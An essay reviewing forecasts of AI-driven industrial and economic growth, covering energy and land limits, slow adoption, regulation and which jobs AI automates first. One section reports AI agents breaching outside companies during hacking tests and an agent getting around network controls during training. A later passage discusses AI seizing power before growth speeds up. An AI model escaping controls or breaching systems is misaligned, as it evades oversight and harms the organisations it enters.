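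These figures are limits for energy alone, and they assume decades of engineering progress. Nobody yet makes the required solar cells at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but it has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Other industries might also take longer to copy. With today's methods, free energy would raise maximum growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel would become the bottleneck. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips could be harder still, since they need long supply chains that nobody can analyse from physics alone.

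### Flies, rats and atomic-scale machines

Forethought estimates the top speed of growth from how quickly populations of living things double. Some bacteria double within hours, but they may be too simple to build complex machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, double within days in ideal conditions. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. Forethought infers that machines might eventually double in days or weeks. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's note adds duckweed, a floating plant that runs on sunlight and doubles within a day or two.

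These examples show that some things can copy themselves quickly, but they are weak evidence about industry. A rat eats food that plants have already made, so its doubling time leaves out most of its supply chain, whereas an automated economy has to start from ore. Organisms also make only more of themselves, mostly from soft materials, while industry needs steel, motors and chips. Duckweed makes its own food, but it still can't make these industrial goods. Binder points out that algae, similarly, can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or send energy over long distances.

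Forethought suggests that small replicators could multiply first and then switch to building complex machines. No fast-breeding organism does this, and humans, the only species that builds machines, take decades to double their numbers.

Making things smaller could still speed up production, partly because small objects have more surface area for their volume and can take in material faster. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimated that a machine shop with human workers could copy itself in about a year. He estimated that running it day and night and shrinking everything to a fifth of its size would cut this to about five weeks. But ovens and electric motors don't speed up this way, and some of the tiny machines would eventually have to make full-sized goods.

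The last of the three stages in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* takes this idea to its limit with atomically precise manufacturing, in which molecular-scale machines would build a wide range of structures atom by atom. Nobody has built a general-purpose machine of this kind, and the main evidence that one could work comes from living cells.

Atomic-scale machines would still need energy. If they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would face the same limits on batteries and cables as Binder's design, and their power supply would take weeks to double. Binder can't rule out that it would double within several days if the machines used all their power where they collected it.

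### Would new ideas come fast enough?

Binder's yearly doublings assume no research, so they don't depend on how hard new ideas are to find, but whether growth keeps accelerating does depend on that. By the estimate for the whole economy, research effort has to double three times to double productivity once.

AI could supply much of that effort. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. They expect this to bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, with smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

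Seven decades of labour-saving technology lowered the maximum growth rate, so even a century of progress might not raise it much. In an automated economy, however, new technology would be designed to save capital and time instead of labour. Past rates of progress may therefore understate how quickly the maximum would rise, but nobody has measured how fast this new kind of progress would be.

Engineers would also need time to build and test each new generation of machines. Suppose each doubling of the growth rate takes at least two years, however many AI researchers work on it. In the example with *n* at 3 and *T* at one year, output would then never become infinite, but it would still reach about 8,000 times its starting level in 6.5 years, compared with 5.7 years without the minimum. With a five-year minimum, reaching that level would take nine years.

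### Energy, heat and land

Energy use on Earth could also grow only about 8,000-fold, or 13 doublings. According to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026), the world produces 633 exajoules of energy a year, and the sunlight that reaches the Earth carries about 8,600 times as much.

Land would run short much earlier. Binder's panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts if they covered all the land on Earth, or roughly 330 times the 18 terawatts people use now. Energy use could then double just over eight times, or five times if the panels covered a tenth of the land.

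Nuclear fusion needs far less land, and the oceans contain enough deuterium, its main fuel, for 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use. If energy use doubled every year, the deuterium would last 34 years, but waste heat would become a problem long before then. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when it would heat the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water. By the same law of radiation, about 250 times today's energy use, or about eight doublings, would warm the planet by roughly 3°C, and feedbacks such as melting ice would add to that. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway.

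The next table shows how long output would take to reach each limit if energy use grew at the same rate as output and the first doubling took one year.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Five doublings (a tenth of the land) | Eight doublings (all land, or 3°C of waste heat) | 13 doublings (all sunlight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth never accelerates | 5 years | 8 years | 13 years |
| 10 | 5 years | 8 years | 11.5 years |
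| 5 | 5 years | 6.5 years | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 4 years | 5 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 | 1.9 years | 2 years | 2 years |

Acceleration makes little difference unless costs fall very quickly. If people reserve nine-tenths of the land for other uses, an *n* of 3 saves only one year compared with no acceleration. Output could grow further than energy use if each product needed less energy, which is easier to achieve for computing than for steel.

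The same limits weaken Forethought's estimate of how fast doublings could become. Forethought calculates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have made so far. It extends the experience curves over that increase and gets doubling times of a few days, a few hours or, in the most aggressive case, less than a second. But a billionfold increase is 30 doublings, and only humanoids could multiply that much. Mines, mills and power stations already exist in huge numbers, and 5% of sunlight is only about 500 times today's energy use, or nine doublings. With an *n* of 3, nine doublings would shorten the doubling time from a year to about six weeks.

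Some materials would run short as well. Binder's panels would use up known reserves of iodine and caesium at about 100 terawatts, and of tin at around 1,000. Seawater contains more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Forethought guesses that resources won't limit growth, because people have always found substitutes or better ways to mine. But they had decades to do so, and an economy that doubles every few months would leave them much less time.

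Growth could continue in space. The Sun's total output is about 44 doublings above humanity's current energy use, but collecting more than the sunlight that reaches Earth would require an industry that nobody has begun to build.

### What earlier accelerations suggest

Growth has sped up enormously before. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), the economist Robin Hanson divides economic history into periods of roughly steady growth. Output doubled about every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting and about every 900 years under farming. In the industrial era it has doubled about every 15 years. The first transition made growth about 250 times as fast, and the second about 60 times. Another speedup of 60 to 250 times would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's original paper used a faster industrial rate and got a doubling time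 of days, though he called the suggestion weak.

Two transitions can't support a precise forecast. If they were random draws from one bell curve (on a logarithmic scale), an 80% prediction interval for the next jump in the growth rate would run from about 3-fold to 5,000-fold, which corresponds to doubling times from five years down to one day. Even this wide range assumes that both jumps were examples of the same process, although one came from farming and the other from machines and fossil fuels. The figures for early output are also mostly guesses based on rough population estimates.

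Hanson's history is more useful against the claim that growth can't change much because it has been steady for a century or two. By 1700, growth had been slow for thousands of years, and anyone who projected that rate forward would have underestimated later growth rates by a factor of about 60.

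## How much could people, firms and governments slow it down?

Binder and Forethought calculate how fast automated industry could grow if people wanted it and were free to build it. In practice, firms need time to learn how to use a new technology, and they may need permission from a regulator or a grid operator. Companies and governments may also choose to hold back a technology that works and is legal.

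### A late start or a slower pace

Each of these delays can either postpone rapid growth or lower its rate. Suppose an automated industry would otherwise double its output every year. The table compares starting five years late with growing at half that rate.

| Output compared with the start | No obstacle | Five-year late start | Half the growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 year | 6 years | 2 years |
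| 8 times | 3 years | 8 years | 6 years |
| 32 times | 5 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1,000 times | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |

A late start costs five years at every level. A slower pace costs little at first, but the loss keeps growing.

Authors often confuse delaying growth with slowing it, perhaps because they have different kinds of gain in mind. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) separates one-off increases in output from lasting increases in growth. In one of its examples, AI automates 90% of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a third, and output rises about 32-fold. This is an upper limit, because it assumes almost unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks. The economy grows 41% a year if the rise takes ten years, and only 9% a year if it takes 40. Slow adoption therefore means slow growth when the gain is one-off. But if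 robots build more robots, growth compounds once it has begun, and slow adoption may only delay the start.

### Why factories took decades to electrify

Electricity is the standard example of slow adoption. American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reports that motors provided less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and about 78% in 1929.

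In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows along the shafts, and every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. Others gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. This typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so those costs fell by less than 1%.

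The large gains came from putting a motor on every machine. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes where the shafts had been. By 1901, manufacturers were reporting that output often rose by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

Most firms still waited until the 1920s to electrify. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives two main reasons: old plants still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable, and power from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. The Dispatch's *The Economics of AI and the Impending Robot Takeover, Part I* (2024) adds that manufacturers were reluctant to abandon their large stock of knowledge about water and steam power. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, also links the delays to power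 transmission and financial markets. Manufacturers there that electrified became more productive than those that did not, so firms that could get electricity benefited from it early.

For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the capital and labour that went into it, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright attribute part of this surge to changes in the labour market after mass immigration ended, so electricity did not cause all of it. Still, the history looks more like a delayed start than a permanently slower pace.

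### Can a firm take on AI like a new employee?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to take decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing AI methods, turning them into products, getting individuals or firms to use those products, and spreading them through society. Something different limits how fast each step can go, so they expect slow economic effects even if AI methods improve very quickly.

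Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so AI would have to learn it on the job, perhaps separately in each firm, because privacy concerns and regulations restrict data sharing. Failures also often appear only in use. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that better AI cannot by itself reform a slow institution. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious.

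Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Factory owners had to rebuild around the electric motor to get much out of it, whereas an office already has desks, managers and procedures for a new engineer. Besiroglu makes a similar argument in *The Great Inflection?* (2023), a debate with Clancy. Earlier machines, Besiroglu argues, automated small parts of production and required many expensive changes elsewhere at the same time, while AI that can do everything a person can do could take over many tasks at once. Such AI could also help plan its own introduction and train the staff.

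Clancy objects that AI may have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice, because the data it needs arrive no faster. But apprenticeships take years, not decades, and a firm could copy an AI that had finished one.

The reply is convincing for human-level AI, at least in cognitive work. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe AI that people supervise, and they decline to predict what comes after it. But a firm that adds AI to existing jobs may get only the equivalent of the early savings on coal. Larger gains would require redesigning the firm, which managers could resist for years unless new competitors forced them to act.

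Firms are adopting AI quickly, but with modest results so far. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census Bureau survey figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok published in August 2026. At that pace, half of all firms would use AI less than five years later. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

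Counting users can exaggerate how far a technology has spread. Binder notes that people took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that computers were expensive, and that many people who try a chatbot hardly use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures are for AI that needs a lot of checking, so we can't infer much from them about how quickly firms would adopt AI that didn't need it.

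The time firms need to learn new methods mostly delays the start of expansion. Existing factories have to change how they work, but each new robot factory can copy the methods of the last one. This delay should therefore matter less with each round of expansion, unless the technology changes so fast that firms have to keep relearning.

### Two decades of driverless cars

In March 2004, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert. None finished the roughly 140-mile course, and the best covered about seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course. Google started its driverless car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. It had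 about 2,500 cars in late 2025, roughly one in every 100,000 vehicles on American roads.

Technical problems explain most of the first fifteen years of self-driving car development. City driving was harder than driving in the desert, where there were no pedestrians or traffic lights, and a car that handles 99% of it is still dangerous. Arizona's governor welcomed driverless testing in 2015, but Waymo needed another five years to open a driverless service to the public there.

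Proving that the cars were safe also took a long time. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner but put more people at risk if the cars were unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such safety concerns kept developers from making each round of testing much larger than the last.

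Cost also mattered. An early laser sensor of the kind these cars used could cost about $75,000. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on its driverless taxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in December 2024.

Comparing Phoenix with San Francisco gives a rough idea of how long the law can delay driverless taxis. California let Waymo charge for fully driverless rides in San Francisco in August 2023, nearly three years after Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. The law probably caused only part of that delay, because San Francisco is also harder to drive in. Legal barriers matter more now that the cars work. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial driverless taxis outside New York City.

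An AI that could already drive as well as a person would avoid most of the technical delay. Companies would still have to show that it was safe, get permits and wait for manufacturers to build the cars. Those steps would probably take several years where the technology is welcome, and much longer elsewhere.

### When permission lowers the growth rate

Construction also needs permission. Texas paused some data-centre connections to its power grid in August 2026. Singapore, whose earlier pause has had longer to take effect, stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and began accepting a limited number of applications again in 2022. The pause limited construction in Singapore but moved much of it to Johor, just across the Malaysian border, where data-centre capacity, including planned sites, grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,000 by 2024.

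Whether a wait for permission lowers the growth rate depends on when it comes. A company that can get permits before buying materials can apply years ahead, so the wait delays only the first round of building. But if each finished factory has to wait for a grid connection, the wait adds to the construction lag in every round. In the earlier example of an industry with a six-month lag, an extra year's wait for each plant would lengthen the doubling time from 14 months to 20.

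A quota slows growth even more. If a regulator approves only ten power stations a year, their number can rise by at most ten a year, no matter how many robots are available to build them.

Clancy expects many small obstacles. Builders need environmental reviews, many professions require licences, and in much of the United States car makers have to sell through dealers. Democracies can change such rules, but usually slowly. Besiroglu answers that the gains from AI would be large enough that people would remove the rules or get around them. Clancy points out that this assumes AI has already become very powerful, which the obstacles might prevent. Besiroglu's argument is therefore stronger once the first automated factories are making large profits than before anyone has built them.

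### The pauses of 2026

During a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations in similar tests, stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

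On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around network controls during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported a few days later that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

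Amodei called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court.

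These events show that a company can stop valuable work quickly after a serious incident. Governments can act quickly too. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release. But none of this was a coordinated slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced its new Gemini model eight days later.

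The short pauses also had little effect on the overall trend. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, a two-week halt to all progress leaves that length less than a tenth below what it would have been. A lasting slowdown would require companies to keep holding back after fixing the immediate problem.

### Does competition defeat restraint?

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company without such a lead might believe that everyone should slow down but still refuse to do so alone.

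Binder applies the same reasoning to governments. If one American state bans the robots, builders will move to another. If the United States bans them and China does not, China will gain a far larger industrial base. Even if both agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from buying or developing the technology. If output doubled every year, a country that started two years before its rival would produce four times as much, and could make four times as many weapons.

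Erdil and Besiroglu find some support in the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s, England banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. Smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and England repealed the bans in the 1840s.

Controls on computing power could also weaken over time. Besiroglu cites an estimate that the cost of training a given AI model falls by about 60% a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $10,000 in ten years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* calls policies to stop the spread of AI brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint.

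Nuclear power and supersonic flight are the usual counterexamples. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from about 17% in the mid-1990s to about 9% in recent years, partly because safety rules and public opposition made reactors slower and more expensive to build. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to stay in commercial service for long, stopped flying in 2003.

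In both cases, though, a country lost little by holding back, because coal and gas could power the same factories and ordinary jets reached the same cities. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, but this gave it no industrial lead that its neighbours had to match. Both technologies were also expensive, so restraint only partly explains their decline. An industry that doubled every year would put far more pressure on other countries to keep up.

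Erdil and Besiroglu think that nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because they offer a large military advantage. They describe arms control as imperfect and judge it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth. But the comparison can also support the opposite view, because nuclear controls greatly limited the spread of the technology even though they failed to stop it. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do.

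An industrial expansion may be easier to control than AI software because nobody can hide thousands of mines, power stations and factories. But governments would still have to agree on what to do about a country that refused to stop.

Restraint by only some countries would probably delay the start of the transformation. If countries with a tenth of the world's economy went ahead while the others refused, they would start with a tenth of the investment, which would delay them by about four years in Binder's simple model. The delay could be much longer if the other countries also withheld advanced chips and machine tools. A worldwide limit on new factories or power stations would lower the growth rate itself for as long as governments enforced it.

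## In what order would the changes come?

Whether people accept robot factories or restrict them will depend partly on what AI has already done by then. Voters who have watched AI take over office jobs for ten years will make different demands from voters who have hardly noticed it.

There are two main accounts of the order. In one, AI takes over AI research early, improves very quickly and only then transforms everything else. In the other, AI spreads through ordinary jobs across the economy, and research is among the last things it takes over completely.

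### Thinking before lifting

Data on physical tasks is scarce and real objects are hard to handle, which are both reasons to expect AI to take over cognitive work first. Forethought adds that cognitive tasks are less varied than physical ones, at least in key fields such as AI research.

Forethought's claim is about physical work that changes from hour to hour, such as wiring a building. Looms and welding robots replaced manual labor long before any machine could write a letter, but this doesn't contradict the claim, because those machines repeat a few motions in a place arranged for them.

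Forethought also expects AI to improve faster than industry can grow. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms become twice as efficient every year or less. Forethought guesses that robot technology takes one to four years to double. At those rates, a dollar spent on AI would buy about 180 times as much after five years, while a dollar spent on robots would buy only 2 to 32 times as much. AI can also be copied quickly. A company can run millions of copies of a new model as soon as training ends, but even with a perfect robot design, it would take years to build the factories needed to make millions of robots.

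Forethought claims that industrial growth would come in three stages. AI would first direct human workers, because that requires only cognitive ability. Robots would replace the workers once human bodies limited further gains, and atomic-scale manufacturing would follow when ordinary factories couldn't get any faster.

The first step is the most certain, since AI can give advice through a headset before anyone has built a capable robot. It could still be short, or affect few workplaces, if good robots arrive soon afterwards or workers refuse to wear the cameras. The place of atomic-scale manufacturing in the order is much less certain. Forethought itself acknowledges that AI might develop it quickly, before ordinary industry has expanded much.

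### Research first

On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, defines three milestones for AI in any sector. AI reaches adequacy when it could keep the sector going without people, however badly. It reaches parity when losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner makes a computer play worse. Farm machinery has not reached even adequacy, because harvests would fall to zero without people, although they would probably fall by well over 90% without the machinery.

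Cotra applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip plants, power stations and everything else AI needs to run. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in research and could reach parity a couple of years later. Millions of AI researchers would then replace today's thousands of human ones, and supremacy might take only another year. The resulting AI could learn physical skills from far less data, so taking over production would mainly require making enough robots.

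In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt compares Cotra's dates with his own. Cotra's median is early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. Greenblatt's medians are early 2031 and late 2034, though his second milestone also requires AI to be better than people at winning wars.

The gap between the median dates for two milestones overstates the likely wait between them. Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for AI that beats top experts at all remote work are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the wait itself is about 1.75 years if research parity comes before 2035. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and a long delay at any step pushes back the later milestone, which makes its median date later.

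The step from research to production is the most disputed. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when, if ever, AI could run mines, factories and chip plants without human help. Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never happen.

There are several reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the first AI workers may be expensive to run, so companies will use them where human salaries are highest. Greater intelligence may also make a researcher vastly more productive, while it seems to matter less in many other jobs. Mistakes are less serious in research than in surgery, because one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. Finally, few regulations require AI researchers to be human,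 and AI companies have detailed records of how their own staff work.

These are good reasons to expect companies to try automating AI research first, but weaker evidence that they will succeed before AI can do most other office jobs.

### Ordinary jobs first

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues for the opposite order. American output per hour of work has grown by about 1.9% a year since 1988. Erdil and Barnett attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, roughly a fifth, to private and public research. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest came from better management, practice and the spread of existing knowledge.

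If research contributed ten times as much and nothing else changed, productivity would grow by 5.5% a year. That would be exceptionally fast for a rich country but far below the 30% that many authors associate with transformative AI. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour overall as on research labour, so AI companies have a larger market in ordinary work.

This accounting probably understates research's contribution. Firms keep buying equipment partly because research keeps improving it, so some of the growth attributed to equipment also depends on research. Erdil and Barnett accept that the data could understate research's role, but they doubt that research explains most productivity growth. They calculate that even if it explained all of it, output would respond only about half as strongly to research spending as to labour.

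Erdil and Barnett also argue that research is harder to automate than it looks. They took 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six could be done with abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important tasks, only one could. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or directing long studies. An AI that could do all this could also do most ordinary jobs, so they expect a "general automation explosion", in which several disruptive waves of job automation come before science speeds up dramatically.

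The example is weak evidence about AI research, where almost all the work happens on a computer. Erdil and Barnett reply that AI researchers still need to manage long projects and work well with others, and that the need to run experiments would soon limit them anyway. They expect software progress on a fixed stock of chips to fade after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency if researchers and computing power substitute for each other no better than labour and capital do in American manufacturing (an elasticity of about 0.7).

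They could be right that broad automation would produce most of the economic gains, even if they are wrong about the order and AI research comes first. The forum post adds that research on chips, weapons and hacking could shift power between countries while contributing little to GDP.

### How much growth before full automation?

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models an economy in which growth comes from broad automation. Investors pay for computing power, more computing power lets AI do more tasks, and some of the extra output goes toward more computing power. Spending comes first because investors anticipate the later gains. While AI still produces little, this spending can exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when Epoch AI released the model. Growth then rises to between 2 and 20 times its usual 3% a year.

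Growth surges well before AI can do every task. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report growth above 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated. Growth above 30% a year requires AI to do about 50% to 70% of tasks.

A simple calculation shows why automating 30% of tasks could be enough. The model's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of about 0.6. If AI did 30% of equally important tasks for almost nothing, and the people who had done them moved to the other 70%, output would rise about 2.5-fold, ignoring machinery and land. Over five years, that is growth of 20% a year. If nobody could change jobs, output would rise only about 1.7-fold, or 12% a year.

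Potlogea and Ho also tested a version in which workers can't move between tasks, investors are unsure how much AI can automate, and AI companies capture only part of the value they create. With 40% of tasks automated, growth was still 12% a year.

GATE's default version is too fast. It predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. It also put the optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. They can't fully explain why real investors spend so much less, and they allow that investors may be considering something the model leaves out. That could be the need for robots, since the model assumes that AI can replace people in every task without them. We also can't use GATE to judge whether research would come first, because it effectively rules out rapid software progress on a fixed supply of chips.

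### What each order predicts

The table compares what we should see before human-level AI if each account is right. Neither side gives a separate forecast for robots, so the row on robots is an inference from their arguments.

| Before human-level AI | Research first | Ordinary jobs first |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | Close to normal until late | Well above normal while people still do many tasks |
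| Investment | Concentrated in AI companies and their chips | Very large, and spread across the economy as firms automate |
| Robot output | Small, growing quickly only after AI improves | Rising as firms automate more kinds of physical work |
| Research | AI research speeds up first, other sciences later | No dramatic acceleration until AI has taken over many other jobs |

Growth and research separate the accounts best. Heavy spending on chips fits both, because ordinary users and AI researchers need the same data centres.

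### Could the decisive change come before growth?

In both accounts, economic growth eventually becomes much faster. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, argues that faster growth could come too late to serve as the sign that AI has become powerful. He is concerned with a point of no return, after which people have lost most of their ability to prevent an AI catastrophe.

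He starts from the fact that AI's abilities would speed up growth after some delay. A loss of control would also result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay. The two could therefore happen years apart, in either order.

Cost is one reason a loss of control might come first. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, but a single copy could advise a political faction. Speeding up the world economy also requires new products, factories and customers, which a seizure of power may not require. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, rival governments keep their best AI secret, so it contributes almost nothing to trade.

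Kokotajlo draws a parallel with European colonisation. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world economic growth did not pick up strongly until the nineteenth century. A commenter objected that Britain's population had grown nearly three times as fast between 1500 and 1700 as in the previous five centuries, so growth in the leading countries did give some warning. Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported his argument less than he had thought.

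His argument shows that a decisive change could come before faster growth, but not that it probably will. Growth and physical output are still good measures of how much steel, power and housing an economy can supply, but they are much less reliable as a warning that people are losing control.

### Three possible beginnings

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) adds a possibility that neither account of the order includes. It describes three illustrative paths:

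- In a *silent intelligence explosion*, AI has modest effects on the world until a breakthrough lets it improve itself rapidly. Very advanced AI then arrives in a society much like today's.
- In a *turbocharged economy*, AI first drives growth in many sectors and speeds up research that still needs people. Governments and firms gain experience with AI workers, but many people lose their jobs.
- On the *epistemics first* path, AI changes how people find information, judge what is true and reach agreements before it can carry out very large tasks on its own.

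Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, because today's AI already seems close to being able to cause important changes and technologies rarely improve in one jump. It tentatively expects AI to reshape how people make decisions before superintelligence arrives. This change might barely show up in GDP, and it could help or harm, since the same tools that improve a government's forecasts could also be used to mislead millions of voters.

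The article gives no dates or measurements for any path. Its most useful point is that people can influence the order. For example, funders could pay for better forecasting and negotiation tools now, so that governments have them before they face harder decisions about AI.

### What had happened by late 2026

The next table separates ability, use and effect. Ability means AI could do something new, use means people adopted it, and effect means something outside the AI industry changed as a result.

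| Domain | Date and evidence | What moved |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | October 2026: OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model, many with machine-checkable proofs, and warned that the others could contain errors | Ability |
| Software | Late 2026: AI could complete tasks that take a person a week. In data from 2022 to 2026, AI tools nearly tripled developers' saved changes but raised releases by only 30% | Ability and use, with a small effect |
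| Cyber operations | July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test | Ability, with an unintended effect |
| Laboratory science | September 2026: Claude found an unusual viral system in 21 hours, but nobody has shown what it does | Ability, though others had studied the system before |
| Robotics | First half of 2026: makers shipped 19,100 humanoids, up from 5,100 a year earlier, mostly for entertainment, research and collecting data | Use, but little of it in industry |
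| Approved drugs | October 2026: the FDA had fully approved no AI-discovered drug, though more of these drugs passed Phase I | Ability to design molecules |
| Economic growth | August 2026: 40% of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27%, but the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed at 37% | Use |

AI tools are unlikely to have raised GDP growth much while most companies report no effect on their profits, although profits and GDP measure different things. Tests of ability can be a misleading guide to economic effects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes GDPval, a set of realistic job tasks that OpenAI assembled with hundreds of experts. GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on these tasks, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted.

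AI's abilities have clearly spread from cognitive work towards physical work, as Forethought expected. Within cognitive work, AI has advanced furthest where a computer can check the result, whether or not the work is research. A program can verify a proof or test software, and a hacker soon knows whether a break-in has worked.

According to METR figures cited in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), the length of tasks that AI completes half the time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in early 2026. Greenblatt thinks that for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the length in early 2026 was already between a month and several years. On such tasks, the AI can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until the program passes.

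When Greenblatt gave AI agents two very large software projects, they completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work, although the code was low-quality. On a problem in AI research, similar agents made between a few days' and just over a week's progress, and they were poor at finding ideas and choosing between them. These are one person's tests, and the research problem was unusually hard because people had already optimised the system well. Still, the results suggest that AI can be very good at the programming in AI research while remaining weak at deciding what to study.

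This partly supports Erdil and Barnett, who doubted that AI would automate research long before other work. But the flat profit figures show little sign of the broad job automation they expected first. So far, whether a computer can check the work has predicted the order of changes better than either account.

### How later stages speed up earlier ones

The order is partly circular, because industrial growth also speeds up AI. Forethought notes that an industrial expansion would greatly increase the supply of energy and chips. It would also provide the equipment that fields such as particle physics need to speed up.

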